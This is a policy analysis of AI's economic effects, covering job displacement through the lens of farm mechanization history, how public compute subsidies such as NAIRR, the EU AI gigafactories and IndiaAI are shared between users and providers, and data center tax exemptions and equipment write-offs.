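Farmers had to wait for complements too. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* notes that inventors developed steam engines for plowing in the 1830s, yet American farms still had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920. Steam tractors were heavy, unreliable and too expensive for most farms. Most farms mechanized only after gasoline engines and lighter general-purpose tractors arrived. AI is already cheap and general-purpose, so firms are now more likely to be waiting for their own organizations to change.

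Those changes may hurt employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more areas and invested more in changing their operations performed better, but were also more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Once the study accounted for those two factors, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no clear link to job cuts. These findings are correlations, and a firm that was already planning to cut staff might reorganize around AI for that reason. But if reorganizing does reduce employment, a program that helps small firms do it could let them catch up with large ones while some of their employees lose their jobs.

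### Is farm history a guide?

People who expect AI to lead to ordinary job switching can point to the cotton picker. Matthews says it led workers to change careers without upending the economic system, though he allows that AI may be different. The economic reasoning is that machines displace people from some tasks but create new ones. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) lists telephone operators, machine technicians and software designers among the new jobs, and notes that two centuries of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment.

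Surveys so far support this view. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a Census Bureau survey that asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. AI had increased it at 2.3 percent of firms, reduced it at 2.0 percent and made no difference at the rest. The survey gives every firm equal weight, so one that hired a single person offsets one that dismissed a thousand. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result among nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and on average they expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three.

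Early surveys can't settle the question, however. In 1940, tractors were still rare in the older plantation states, and most planters there would truthfully have said that machines had not changed how many people they employed. Those answers would have been a poor guide to how many people planters employed in the 1950s.

New jobs can also take decades to make up for old ones. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that British wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose. Wages caught up only after the middle of the 19th century, too late for many of the hand-loom weavers whose trade the power loom had destroyed.

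*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that earlier automation may be the wrong precedent for AI. Industrial machines took over physical tasks, and people moved into work that required more thinking. AI takes over the thinking, so there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". A sufficiently general AI could also do the new jobs that displaced workers find, whereas a mechanical cotton picker could not do the factory jobs that former field workers took in Chicago. The AI's owners could also sell it everywhere at once.

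From 1930 to 1960, the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from nearly 20 million to less than 3 million, because tractors replaced their labor and no other industry needed it. The disagreement about AI is largely over whether people will keep finding work that machines cannot do more cheaply, as the pickers did, or will run out of such work like the horses and mules.

Carvalho presents mass replacement of workers as an unlikely but growing possibility, and some evidence suggests it is not imminent. Kishtainy cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, which found most of the conditions for a complete takeover by machines far from met, partly because so much work is physical. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two in its overall ranking, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

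These tests measure current abilities, and AI is improving quickly. Physical work also offers less security than it seems to. If millions of office workers moved into it, they would push down wages for everyone already doing it, much as dismissed croppers added to the supply of day labor in the 1930s. Some people could be much worse off even if nearly everyone still had a job.

A third view is that institutions decide whether workers gain. Carvalho summarizes Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's argument in *Power and Progress* that new technology raises wages when workers have bargaining power and when machines make them more useful instead of replacing them. Eastwood's *5 investments to close the gap between AI wealth and welfare* describes similar work by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon. They compare AI with the car, which became broadly useful after societies built roads and introduced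 traffic laws, licenses and insurance. Their proposals for AI include retraining, new labor standards and tax changes that would make replacing people less attractive.

The cotton case supports the claim that policy matters, but it gives less reason to expect good policy. The government wrote a clause to protect tenants but let planters help decide whether they had complied with it. Listing useful institutions doesn't settle who would control them.

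Carvalho warns that powerful people may support public education and welfare partly because they need workers, so their support could disappear if AI removes that need. Planters dismissed many tenants once they needed fewer, but needing workers had not made them generous before. Croppers also had little influence in Washington, partly because so few could vote. Most office workers can vote, which gives them some say over policy even if employers come to need them less.

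## Public compute and who keeps a compute subsidy

Several governments now pay for part of the compute that start-ups and universities use. How much of the subsidy the users keep depends on how the government pays. A government can own machines and give out time on them, give users vouchers to spend at commercial clouds, or cover part of a provider's costs.

### Where the money goes first

When a government owns the computers, it pays the chip maker and the builder, and users apply for hours at little or no charge. No cloud company can raise the price of those hours, although the chip maker can still charge the government more for chips. Because the hours are free or nearly free, a committee has to decide who gets them. Some hours will replace compute that users would have paid for anyway. If a start-up was about to rent $50,000 of compute and gets it free, it saves $50,000 but does no additional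 research.

With vouchers, the user gets a credit and the cloud company gets the money. The cloud company can then raise its prices, and the incidence formula gives a rough idea of how far. Suppose chips are scarce, with a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of 0.8. If every customer had a voucher worth $1 an hour, the hourly price would rise by 80 cents. Real programs cover only a small fraction f of the hours sold, which makes the price rise much smaller:

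**r = f × s × e_D / (e_S + e_D)**

If vouchers worth $1 an hour cover one hour in every hundred, the price rises by 0.8 cents an hour and voucher holders keep more than 99 cents of each dollar. But customers without vouchers pay the extra 0.8 cents too. Over a hundred hours, chip owners therefore gain 80 cents per dollar of public money, the same as if everyone had a voucher. During a shortage, a voucher helps the firm that gets it and slightly hurts its competitors.

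A subsidy for a provider's costs goes first to the provider, which decides how much to pass on. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes two Chinese city programs that cover part of AI companies' computing costs. Beijing budgets 100 million yuan a year and pays up to 30 percent of the cost, while Shenzhen budgets 500 million and pays up to half.

There is almost no good data on who gained from any of these programs, so economists have used theory to work out the likely effects. Two of these analyses reach conclusions that the competitive formula would not predict.

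### A subsidy for firms that use an AI model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a subsidy for each unit of AI use. The subsidy goes to a "deployer", a firm that adapts a developer's AI model into a product such as a coding assistant.

In the first period, an established developer sets a fee per unit of use and decides how open to make its model. It can, for instance, publish the model's weights or tools for adapting it. The deployer decides how much work to put into adapting the model, and the public decides how much to use the product. In the second period, a rival developer offers another model at a low fee. The deployer picks one of the two models and adapts it, and the public again decides how much to use the product.

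A better product attracts more use, and a single number, Q, stands for both. If θ is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, s is the subsidy and c measures how hard the model is to adapt, the deployer's best choice in the first period is:

**Q = (1 + openness) × (θ + s − fee) / 2c**

Openness therefore increases use, but what the developer publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adapt later. The developer is protected from this risk because the deployer learns how to adapt the developer's model by using it, and in the basic version of the analysis none of that knowledge carries over to the rival's model. If k is the strength of this learning, the deployer stays with the established developer when k × Q is at least as large as the openness.

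The developer chooses among three strategies:

- "Harvest": charge a high fee, open the model fully and let the deployer leave in the second period.
- "Defend": charge a high fee but restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- "Dominate": charge a low fee at first, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though the model is more open.

Stronger learning moves the developer from Harvest to Defend and then to Dominate.

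A small subsidy can reverse the last step. Additional use is worth more to a developer when its fee is high, so the subsidy can make it abandon the low fee. The table applies the formulas to the values that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their subsidy result (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.50 or 0.80, openness of at most 1.5 and a subsidy of 0.50), with learning strength k = 0.185 and units treated as dollars.

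| | No subsidy | 50-cent subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's strategy | Dominate | Defend |
| Fee in the first period | $0.80 | $2.50 |
| Deployer's payment after the subsidy | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| Openness in the first period | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Use in the first period | 3.43 | 2.08 |
| Use in the second period | 8.59 | 8.13 |
| Developer's profit | $9.62 | $11.70 |
| Deployer's profit | $25.24 | $22.22 |
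| Benefit to the public from using the product | $42.75 | $35.22 |
| Cost to the government | $0 | $5.10 |

In this example, a 50-cent subsidy raises the fee by $1.70. The government spends $5.10, the developer gains $2.08, and the deployer and the public are worse off than with no subsidy. In the competitive formula, by contrast, buyers and sellers divide the subsidy and neither can lose from it.

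The subsidy can also do a lot of good. When learning is weaker (k = 0.06), the developer starts from Defend, and the same subsidy moves it to Harvest. The developer then opens the model fully, total use rises from 7.0 to 18.4, and both developers gain, as do the deployer and the public.

Both results hold only in narrow ranges of k. With these values, the harmful switch happens when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, and the helpful one when k is between 0.050 and 0.066. The analysis covers k from zero to about 0.255. Nobody has measured k, so the width of a range does not show how likely the outcome is. But for most of the values analyzed, the developer keeps its strategy and its fee, and the deployer keeps the whole subsidy.

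That last result is also artificial, because the developer can choose only two fees. A single seller that could set any fee and had no future rival to worry about would charge (θ + s) / 2, so its fee would rise by half of any subsidy. In practice, the developer seems more likely to take a sizable part of the subsidy through a modest price rise than to leave its fee unchanged or triple it. Similarly, a study of housing vouchers cited by Xu and colleagues found that when a program made vouchers more generous across the board, rents went up and the quality of housing barely improved.

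The exact numbers are less useful than the warning that a developer can respond in more than one way. If a government froze the fee as a condition of the subsidy, the developer could still withdraw tools or documentation, which would raise deployers' other costs. Xu and colleagues also find that the low-fee strategy can disappear when deployers can reuse their experience with another developer's model. In that case, there would be no introductory discount for a subsidy to eliminate.

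### A subsidy for the company that provides the model

Qian, Mehra and Liu instead analyze a payment to the provider. Their setting has one provider of an AI model and two competing firms that build products on it, such as legal assistants. The firms improve their products by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data) on the provider's machines.

The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished product. The two firms then choose how much data to fine-tune on. After seeing each other's quality, they set their prices, and then consumers buy. A firm that charges less or offers better quality than its rival takes some of the rival's customers.

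Two costs rise with the square of the amount of data, V. The provider pays c_F × V² for computing, and each firm pays c_V × V² to clean and prepare its data. The government covers a fraction of the provider's computing cost.

Qian and colleagues prove that consumers and the provider always gain from the subsidy. It lowers the provider's costs, so the provider cuts the fine-tuning price to attract more data, and the products improve. The two firms in the middle also gain when c_F is below a certain level, but they lose when it is above that level.

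An example shows why. Suppose the government pays 30 percent of computing costs, as Beijing's program can. Let c_V be 0.6, set both kinds of competition (on price and on quality) at a strength of 1, and let the unmodified model have a quality of 9. Solving the equations for cheap and expensive computing gives:

| | Cheap computing (c_F = 0.2) | Expensive computing (c_F = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning price | $0.63 → $0.42 | $2.36 → $2.14 |
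| Price per use | $5.14 → $5.15 | $5.04 → $5.05 |
| Data used by each firm | 4.1 → 4.5 | 1.3 → 1.6 |
| Provider's gain per $100 of subsidy | $92 | $77 |
| The two firms' gain per $100 | $23 | −$9 |
| Consumers' gain per $100 | $113 | $65 |

When computing is expensive, the firms fine-tune on little data, so a lower price saves them little. The lower price also leads them to use about 30 percent more data. Each firm then earns $1.04 more from its customers after paying to use the model, but it pays the provider $0.53 more for fine-tuning, despite the lower price, and spends $0.66 more on preparing the data. Each would be better off if neither had added data, but a firm that held back alone would lose customers to the other.

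The gains can add up to more than the subsidy because the provider and the firms had been charging more than their costs, which kept both quality and sales too low. Whether the subsidy looks worthwhile therefore depends on whose gains a government counts. Qian and colleagues call a subsidy cost-effective if consumers gain more than the government spends. They find that a subsidy can pass this test only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. The subsidy in the right-hand column fails because consumers gain only $65 per $100 spent. If the provider's and the firms' profits count too, the total is $133 and the subsidy looks worthwhile. A European or Indian government subsidizing an American provider might well leave out the provider's $77, which would reduce the total to $56.

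Even a subsidy that passes the test can be too large. Above a certain rate, firms fine-tune so much that the cost to the government grows faster than the benefit to consumers.

The main weakness of this analysis is its assumption that the provider has no competitors. A provider that feared losing both firms to another company would probably pass on more of the money. Neither analysis includes a firm that cannot afford to start. In both, every firm already uses AI, and the subsidy changes only how much. Cheap credit mattered for tractors because some farmers couldn't have bought one without it, and governments usually defend public compute in the same way. A university laboratory that gets its first thousand hours of compute may benefit far more than these equations can show.

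### Programs in late 2026

The main programs differ more in who owns the machines than in whom they are meant to help.

| Program | Who owns the machines | Size | Who can get time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Federal agencies, universities and companies that donate time | More than 800 projects since 2024 | Researchers, teachers and some small firms |
| EU AI Factories | Mostly public supercomputing centers | 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas" | Researchers, public bodies and firms, with free support for small ones |
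| EU AI gigafactories | Private or mixed consortia | Up to seven planned, none selected | Public and private users, including large cloud companies |
| UK AI Research Resource | Public, hosted by universities | About £300 million in its first phase | Researchers and small firms |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | About $500 million for compute over five years | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |
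| CalCompute, California | To be decided | No money in the law that created it | To be decided |

The US program, NAIRR, began as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with federal computers and with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the program, is now making it permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it on $35 million over five years, according to the center (Bruch 2026). That money pays for coordination and management but not for research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In 2023, the federal task force that designed NAIRR recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years.

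NAIRR therefore depends on machines that agencies already own and on what its more than 25 private partners choose to give. For users, donated time has the advantages of a free public machine, but the donor can withdraw it. Donating may also be good marketing, because a laboratory that builds its software around one company's cloud will find it easier to keep buying from that company when the donation ends. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of learning.

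Britain's program owns its main machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in 2025. The program's funding shows that public compute is vulnerable to changes of government. In 2024 a new government dropped £500 million that its predecessor had promised for expanding the program's computing capacity, and the next year it announced a plan to make that capacity twenty times larger by 2030.

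The IndiaAI Mission comes closest to a voucher. Cloud companies bid to supply hours on different types of chip, and had to match the lowest bid for each type to get on the approved list. The government pays up to 40 percent of an eligible user's bill. By late 2025 the companies had offered more than 38,000 chips. Because the tender fixes the price, a supplier can't respond to the subsidy by charging more until the next tender, but it can leave. Rental prices rose 30 percent in early 2026. If the market price rises that much above a listed price of $1.00 an hour, the supplier can get $1.30 by selling its hours to someone else.

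California's CalCompute is still a plan. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, set up a group to design the public cloud and report by January 1, 2027, but even that work depends on funding from the legislature.

Published results are mostly counts of activity. NSF reports that NAIRR has supported over 800 projects and thousands of researchers and students, and that some of their work would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. That is plausible, but a project count can't show how many would have found computing time elsewhere. Programs that score applications could find out fairly cheaply by comparing applicants who scored just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so later differences in papers, products or funding would mostly reflect the computing time.

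### Europe's advance purchase of computing time

The EU's existing AI Factories are attached to public supercomputers. In July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, invited consortia to build up to seven planned gigafactories under a different model. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer" that should help attract more than €20 billion of private investment. Each gigafactory needs at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best-equipped AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

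Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but the consortium has to finance construction itself. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical analysis of the tender documents, reports that the EU can buy time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that participating countries must at least match the EU's purchase. If the equipment cost €3 billion, the EU could buy up to €510 million of time.

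The EU could give up to four AI gigafactory projects €500 million each and three larger ones €1 billion each, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. The total would be €5 billion, or €10 billion with matching national money. But the EU has committed only €1 billion so far, according to Open Future. The other €4 billion depends on a budget that European governments have not yet agreed on.

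The public gets compute hours for its money, and the operator gains mainly from the guaranteed revenue. If lenders charge one percentage point less on €3 billion of debt because some of the revenue is certain, the operator saves €30 million a year. If several strong consortia bid for the contract at each site, competition should push them to offer the public cheaper hours or better terms. If only one bids, it can keep most of the saving.

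Competition has been slow to appear. In October the EU had received no bids and moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was only weak evidence of low competition, since three weeks remained and bidders on large contracts often wait until the end. But EuroHPC JU later moved one part of the tender to February 2027 so that countries could finish approving their budgets. The deadline for the other part is now December 30, to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

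The tender also favors customers who are already large. Bidders have to show demand with letters of intent or advance contracts, and Open Future notes that the rules let "hyperscalers", the giant cloud companies, be early anchor customers. A start-up that doesn't yet know whether its product will work can hardly promise to buy computing time in 2028, but Microsoft or Amazon can. Bidders that rely on a few big customers are asked for a plan to diversify over time. That could work, but by then those customers may hold long contracts for the best computing hours.

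### Which allocation rules protect small applicants?

The EU regulation behind the gigafactories is worded much like the clause that failed to protect cotton tenants. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), countries should provide a "reasonable share" of computing time on their AI Factories and gigafactories to EuroHPC, which should use it mainly for start-ups and small firms. The contribution is voluntary and covers only time that is available and not already committed. If large customers book all the time, EuroHPC will have none to give small firms. Reserving a fixed percentage of hours before signing any commercial contracts would be much safer.

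The original proposal for that regulation included free access for public-law users and some small and growing firms, according to BILL, a legislative alert service. Free access helps with price, but without guaranteed hours these users could still be last in line for compute.

A cap on compute hours is useful only if it covers the combined use of all applicants under the same owner. Otherwise a company could multiply its allowance with subsidiaries, as farms did with partnerships. Programs should also check who funds an applicant, since a large developer could support a nominally independent laboratory and take the results.

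Application costs weigh most on small allotments, for the same reason that the government lost money on $85 crop loans. An application that takes 40 hours at $50 an hour costs $2,000, which is worth paying to get $200,000 of computing time but hardly worth it for $3,000. A short form for small allotments, with detailed review only for big ones, would keep the cost in proportion and let newcomers build a record before asking for more. Requiring matching money would screen out people without capital, as collateral requirements did in the 1930s.

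Someone also has to decide who gets the compute. Planters sat on the committees that heard tenants' complaints, and in a small field like AI, the best-qualified reviewers often work for, or get money from, the companies that apply. Programs can at least exclude reviewers with a stake in the outcome and publish each recipient's name and the compute hours it received. Publishing this is easy and is probably the most useful of these rules, because it lets outsiders check whether the other rules are working.

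A public compute program also has to decide how widely to spread its computing time. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, divided equally among 800 projects, would give each about seven chips for the year. That is enough for much academic work but far too few to train a large model. India has instead concentrated part of its program. In 2025 its largest allotment, 4,096 Nvidia chips, went to a single start-up, Sarvam AI, to build an Indian language model. Sarvam was small next to its foreign competitors, and the government had chosen it openly to build a national model, so this isn't necessarily a case of capture by a large applicant. But a government that wants to support both many users and a few large projects should give each group its own budget, because a single training run can otherwise use up the hours of hundreds of smaller users.

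Vouchers and subsidized hours also need protection against suppliers. A price fixed by tender, as in India, limits what a cloud company can charge. Letting users take their credit to another supplier also helps, if they can move their data and software too.

### The case against public compute

Public compute programs are tiny compared with private spending. Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, while the €10 billion of public money for Europe's gigafactories covers up to seven sites over several years, and most of it is not yet certain. NAIRR's operations budget of $7 million a year is about what Anthropic spends every hour and a half. Sums like these won't create a rival to the leading developers, but they look more reasonable if the aim is to let academics test AI models, study their safety or train smaller ones for science, which takes far fewer chips.

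Critics also worry that public machines will soon be out of date. If chips keep improving by 30 percent a year, the same money will buy 3.7 times as much computing after five years. The risk is especially high for the gigafactories because consortia chosen in early 2027 have up to 18 months to begin operating. If they order chips at the start of that period, they'll get about a third less computing for their money than if they could order at the end.

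For an ordinary public machine, though, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because a chip bought early starts working early. Suppose a government has enough money for 100 units of capacity today. If it buys them all at once, it gets 500 unit-years of computing over five years. If it spends a fifth of the money each year, it gets about 450 unit-years, or 10 percent less, but finishes with 181 units of capacity instead of 100. These figures leave out electricity and repairs. Governments often buy everything at once, because a single large supercomputer is easier to announce than five annual purchases.

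Renting compute would avoid the problem of aging machines and let a program start within weeks. But the government would have to pay market prices during shortages, when users need help most. A mixture seems sensible, with public machines for steady demand and rented hours for peaks.

Dependence on the same few suppliers is harder to fix. The gigafactories are supposed to make Europe less reliant on American technology, and the regulation requires European companies or individuals to control the entity that represents each consortium. But the chips will still come from the United States, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. European start-ups may win part of the procurement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, but they can't yet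 supply chips on this scale.

Technical requirements can make this worse. In November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that stricter rules on chip performance were pushing the consortia toward Nvidia's most expensive products. When only one company's chips can meet the rules, that company has little reason to offer a discount, and it can end up with much of the subsidy without applying for it. Setting the requirement in useful computing per euro, rather than performance per chip, would let AMD and others compete for the order.

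## Tax breaks and public finance for data centers, and what the public gets in return

American governments give up far more money in tax breaks for data center owners than they spend on computing time for other users. Virginia alone gave up $1.94 billion in sales tax on data center equipment in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The national program that gives researchers computing time costs about $7 million a year to run. The federal government also lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately, lends money to the utilities that supply them with power, and helps pay for chip factories.

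Most of this support grows with the amount of property a company buys, just as acreage payments grew with the amount of cotton land a planter owned. But planters received money for leaving land idle, while data center companies have to build something to get support, which creates work for builders and electricians.

### State sales-tax exemptions

A company that buys a server usually owes state sales tax on it. At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centers, according to the *2026 tax preference review* by Washington State's legislative auditor (2026). The most common incentive is a waiver of this sales tax. The waiver is valuable because data centers replace their equipment about every five years. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, estimates that a $5 billion data center could spend over $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment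 (cited in Fortune, 2026). At Texas's rate of 6.25 percent, the owner would save $62.5 million on $1 billion of purchases.

According to the Texas Tribune (2026), a data center qualifies for Texas's sales tax exemption if it is larger than 100,000 square feet and its owner invests $200 million over five years and creates at least 20 jobs that pay 120 percent of the area's median salary. A longer exemption, lasting up to 20 years, requires 250,000 square feet, $500 million and 40 jobs. Texas also waives sales tax on the electricity these centers use. A small firm that buys one server for its office does not get these exemptions.

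The cost of these tax breaks has grown far beyond what legislators expected. Gainey (2026) reports in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state* that Texas first expected to lose at most $14 million in a two-year budget, and now projects a loss of more than $3 billion for 2028–29. Virginia's exemption costs about 900 times the original estimate. Wisconsin made no estimate when it passed its exemption in 2023, and Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports that the state is set to forgo more than $2 billion. These programs have no fixed budget, so the cost rises automatically with every company that qualifies.

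| | Sales tax forgone | Jobs | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 | 1,610 added that year | 90% of the investment depended on the exemption |
| Texas | $3.2 billion over two years (2025 forecast) | At least 20 or 40 required per site | 6 of 20 audited sites broke the terms |
| Georgia | $474 million in fiscal 2025 | 10,146 attributed to the exemption, mostly in construction | 30% of data centers depended on it |
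| Washington, urban counties | $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026 | 53 permanent jobs at family wages | Companies built no new data centers with it |

The Virginia figures come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Dividing the state's $1.94 billion by the 9,395 people who work at the participating data centers gives $207,000 per job for the year. Including another 22,107 jobs that the state attributes to the data centers elsewhere in the economy lowers this to $62,000. The companies supplied the employment and investment data, and nobody in the state government checked it.

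### Would the companies have built anyway?

An exemption can raise a government's total revenue if it attracts enough new investment. Let T be the sales tax that state and local governments forgo, R the other taxes they collect from the data centers, and b the share of the investment that would not have come without the exemption. With the exemption, they collect R. Without it, they would collect both taxes, but only on the investment that came anyway, or (1 − b)(R + T). The exemption raises revenue if:

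**b > T / (R + T)**

Virginia exempted data center investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 from $3.23 billion in taxes, and it expects those investments to bring in $5.35 billion in state and local revenue over five years. On those figures, the exemption pays for itself if more than 38 percent of the investment would not have happened without it. Virginia assumes that share is 90 percent. If it were 30 percent, as researchers estimated for Georgia, Virginia and its localities would lose about $660 million.

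The threshold is probably higher than 38 percent because Virginia's estimate of R includes taxes from jobs elsewhere in the economy and leaves out local incentives, and the formula ignores the cost of public services. If R were half as large, the threshold would be 55 percent. In Georgia, the data centers that researchers attributed to the exemption paid the state $41.5 million in fiscal 2025, or about 9 cents for each dollar forgone, according to Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary by the state auditor. That figure omits local property taxes, which would be $27.8 million a year for a typical three-building complex near Atlanta.

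Nobody can observe where a company would have built under different tax rules, so both the 90 and the 30 percent are educated guesses. Even if Virginia's guess is right, much of its gain may come at other states' expense, because a company that chooses Virginia over Ohio for tax reasons adds to Virginia's revenue but not to the number of American data centers. Each state may have good reason to keep its exemption, even though the states together would collect more if they all ended theirs.

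Local governments have more to gain than states. Of the $5.35 billion Virginia expects, $3.63 billion would go to localities. Data centers provide 40 percent of tax revenue in Loudoun County, which has used the money to build schools and keep other taxes low, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. The state budget bears much of the cost, which helps explain why the main fight over repeal took place in the legislature.

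*Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026), from the National Taxpayers Union, a group that advocates lower taxes, argues that these exemptions are not subsidies because states ordinarily exempt business equipment from sales tax. States have a good reason to do this: if they tax both a server and the service that runs on it, customers may pay tax on top of tax. But that reason applies to every firm's servers. Texas requires a $200 million investment, so its exemption favors companies large enough to make one.

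### What an immediate write-off is worth

Under ordinary federal rules, a company deducts the cost of a computer from its taxable profit over six tax years, starting with 20 percent in the first. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently lets companies deduct the full cost at once for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expects this to reduce federal revenue by $362.7 billion from 2025 to 2034. That estimate covers equipment in every industry, from farm machinery to servers. Technology companies claimed about 13 percent of such deductions in 2022.

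Suppose a firm can spend $100,000 on a server or on wages. The corporate tax rate is 21 percent, and the firm discounts future tax savings at 8 percent a year. The firm could already deduct wages in full immediately, but it also owes 7.65 percent payroll tax on them.

| | Server | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Price or pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $0 | $7,650 |
| Cost after tax, ordinary rules | $81,599 | $85,043 |
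| Cost after tax, immediate write-off | $79,000 | $85,043 |

The write-off makes the server $2,599 cheaper and leaves the cost of the employee unchanged. If the server could do the employee's work, the firm would pay up to about $104,200 for it under the ordinary rules and $107,650 with the write-off. The firm might therefore replace the employee with a machine that costs more than the employee's pay.

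The write-off is worth about $26 million on $1 billion of equipment. The Texas sales-tax exemption would be worth about $49 million, after allowing for the federal deduction the owner could have taken for the sales tax. But the write-off gives companies more cash in the short term than these figures suggest, because it cuts the first-year tax bill by $210 million, compared with $42 million under the ordinary rules. A company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing tax.

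The government still taxes unusually high profits. By allowing the full deduction, it in effect pays 21 percent of the server's price in return for 21 percent of what the server brings in. If the $100,000 server brings in $108,000 a year later, the $22,680 tax only repays the government's $21,000 with 8 percent interest. If it brings in $200,000, the government collects $42,000.

Two Democratic senators have proposed denying the write-off to AI data centers. In the Tax Foundation's *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that Mark Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. By 2034 it would be reducing revenue, because companies would be taking deductions the bill had made them postpone. Lautz and colleagues are right that the bill mostly changes when companies pay, but paying later is valuable, as the $2,599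 shows. A bigger problem is that the bill applies to data centers used at least 20 percent for AI without explaining how to measure this, so companies would have good reason to report a share just below 20 percent.

### Taxes on labor and equipment since 2020

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The effective rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after a 2017 tax cut. More generous write-offs caused about half of that decline.

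In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever costs less after tax. At the margin the two cost nearly the same, so automating one more task saves the firm very little. But the displaced worker may not find another job, partly because high labor taxes already keep employment too low. The researchers calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, and that adopting them would raise employment by 4 percent. If those rates were politically impossible, a 10 percent tax on automation alone would raise employment by 1.1 percent. These estimates depend on how readily people work or save more when taxes fall, which economists have found hard to measure.

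Under the 2017 law, the immediate write-off for equipment began to shrink in 2023 and would have ended in 2027. The 2025 law restored it and kept individual income tax rates at the levels already in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much taxes reduce the return on an investment that just breaks even.

| Corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
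|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Equipment bought with borrowed money | −10.7% | −21.2% |
| Commercial buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

A negative rate means that the tax system subsidizes the investment on balance. The Congressional Research Service uses a different method from Acemoglu and colleagues, so its 3.3 percent is not directly comparable with their 5 percent, but by both estimates equipment is taxed very lightly compared with labor. The Cato Institute (2026) rejects the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor. The dispute depends partly on which capital is counted, because rates on new equipment are close to zero while buildings, land and unusually high profits face substantial tax.

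In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth could raise annual federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. They warn that the gain could be smaller if income shifts from workers to owners of capital.

### Public loans and chip grants

The largest federal loans connected with data centers go to electric utilities. In February 2026 the government closed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) says the package will save customers more than $7 billion. Latitude Media reports that it will help pay for gas plants, batteries and power lines as the utilities prepare for data centers and new factories. The department closed a separate $5.1 billion package for a Midwestern utility in October,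 and Power Magazine puts the department's total lending authority at more than $289 billion.

The savings come from lower interest. If the federal rate is one percentage point below what the utilities would otherwise pay, they save $265 million a year on $26.5 billion, or $7 billion in about 26 years. State regulators set these utilities' prices and can require them to pass the savings on to customers, but data centers are customers too and will receive part of the savings. Even with the loans, utilities could build plants for data centers that never open. Other customers could then have to pay for the plants, and taxpayers could lose money if a utility defaulted.

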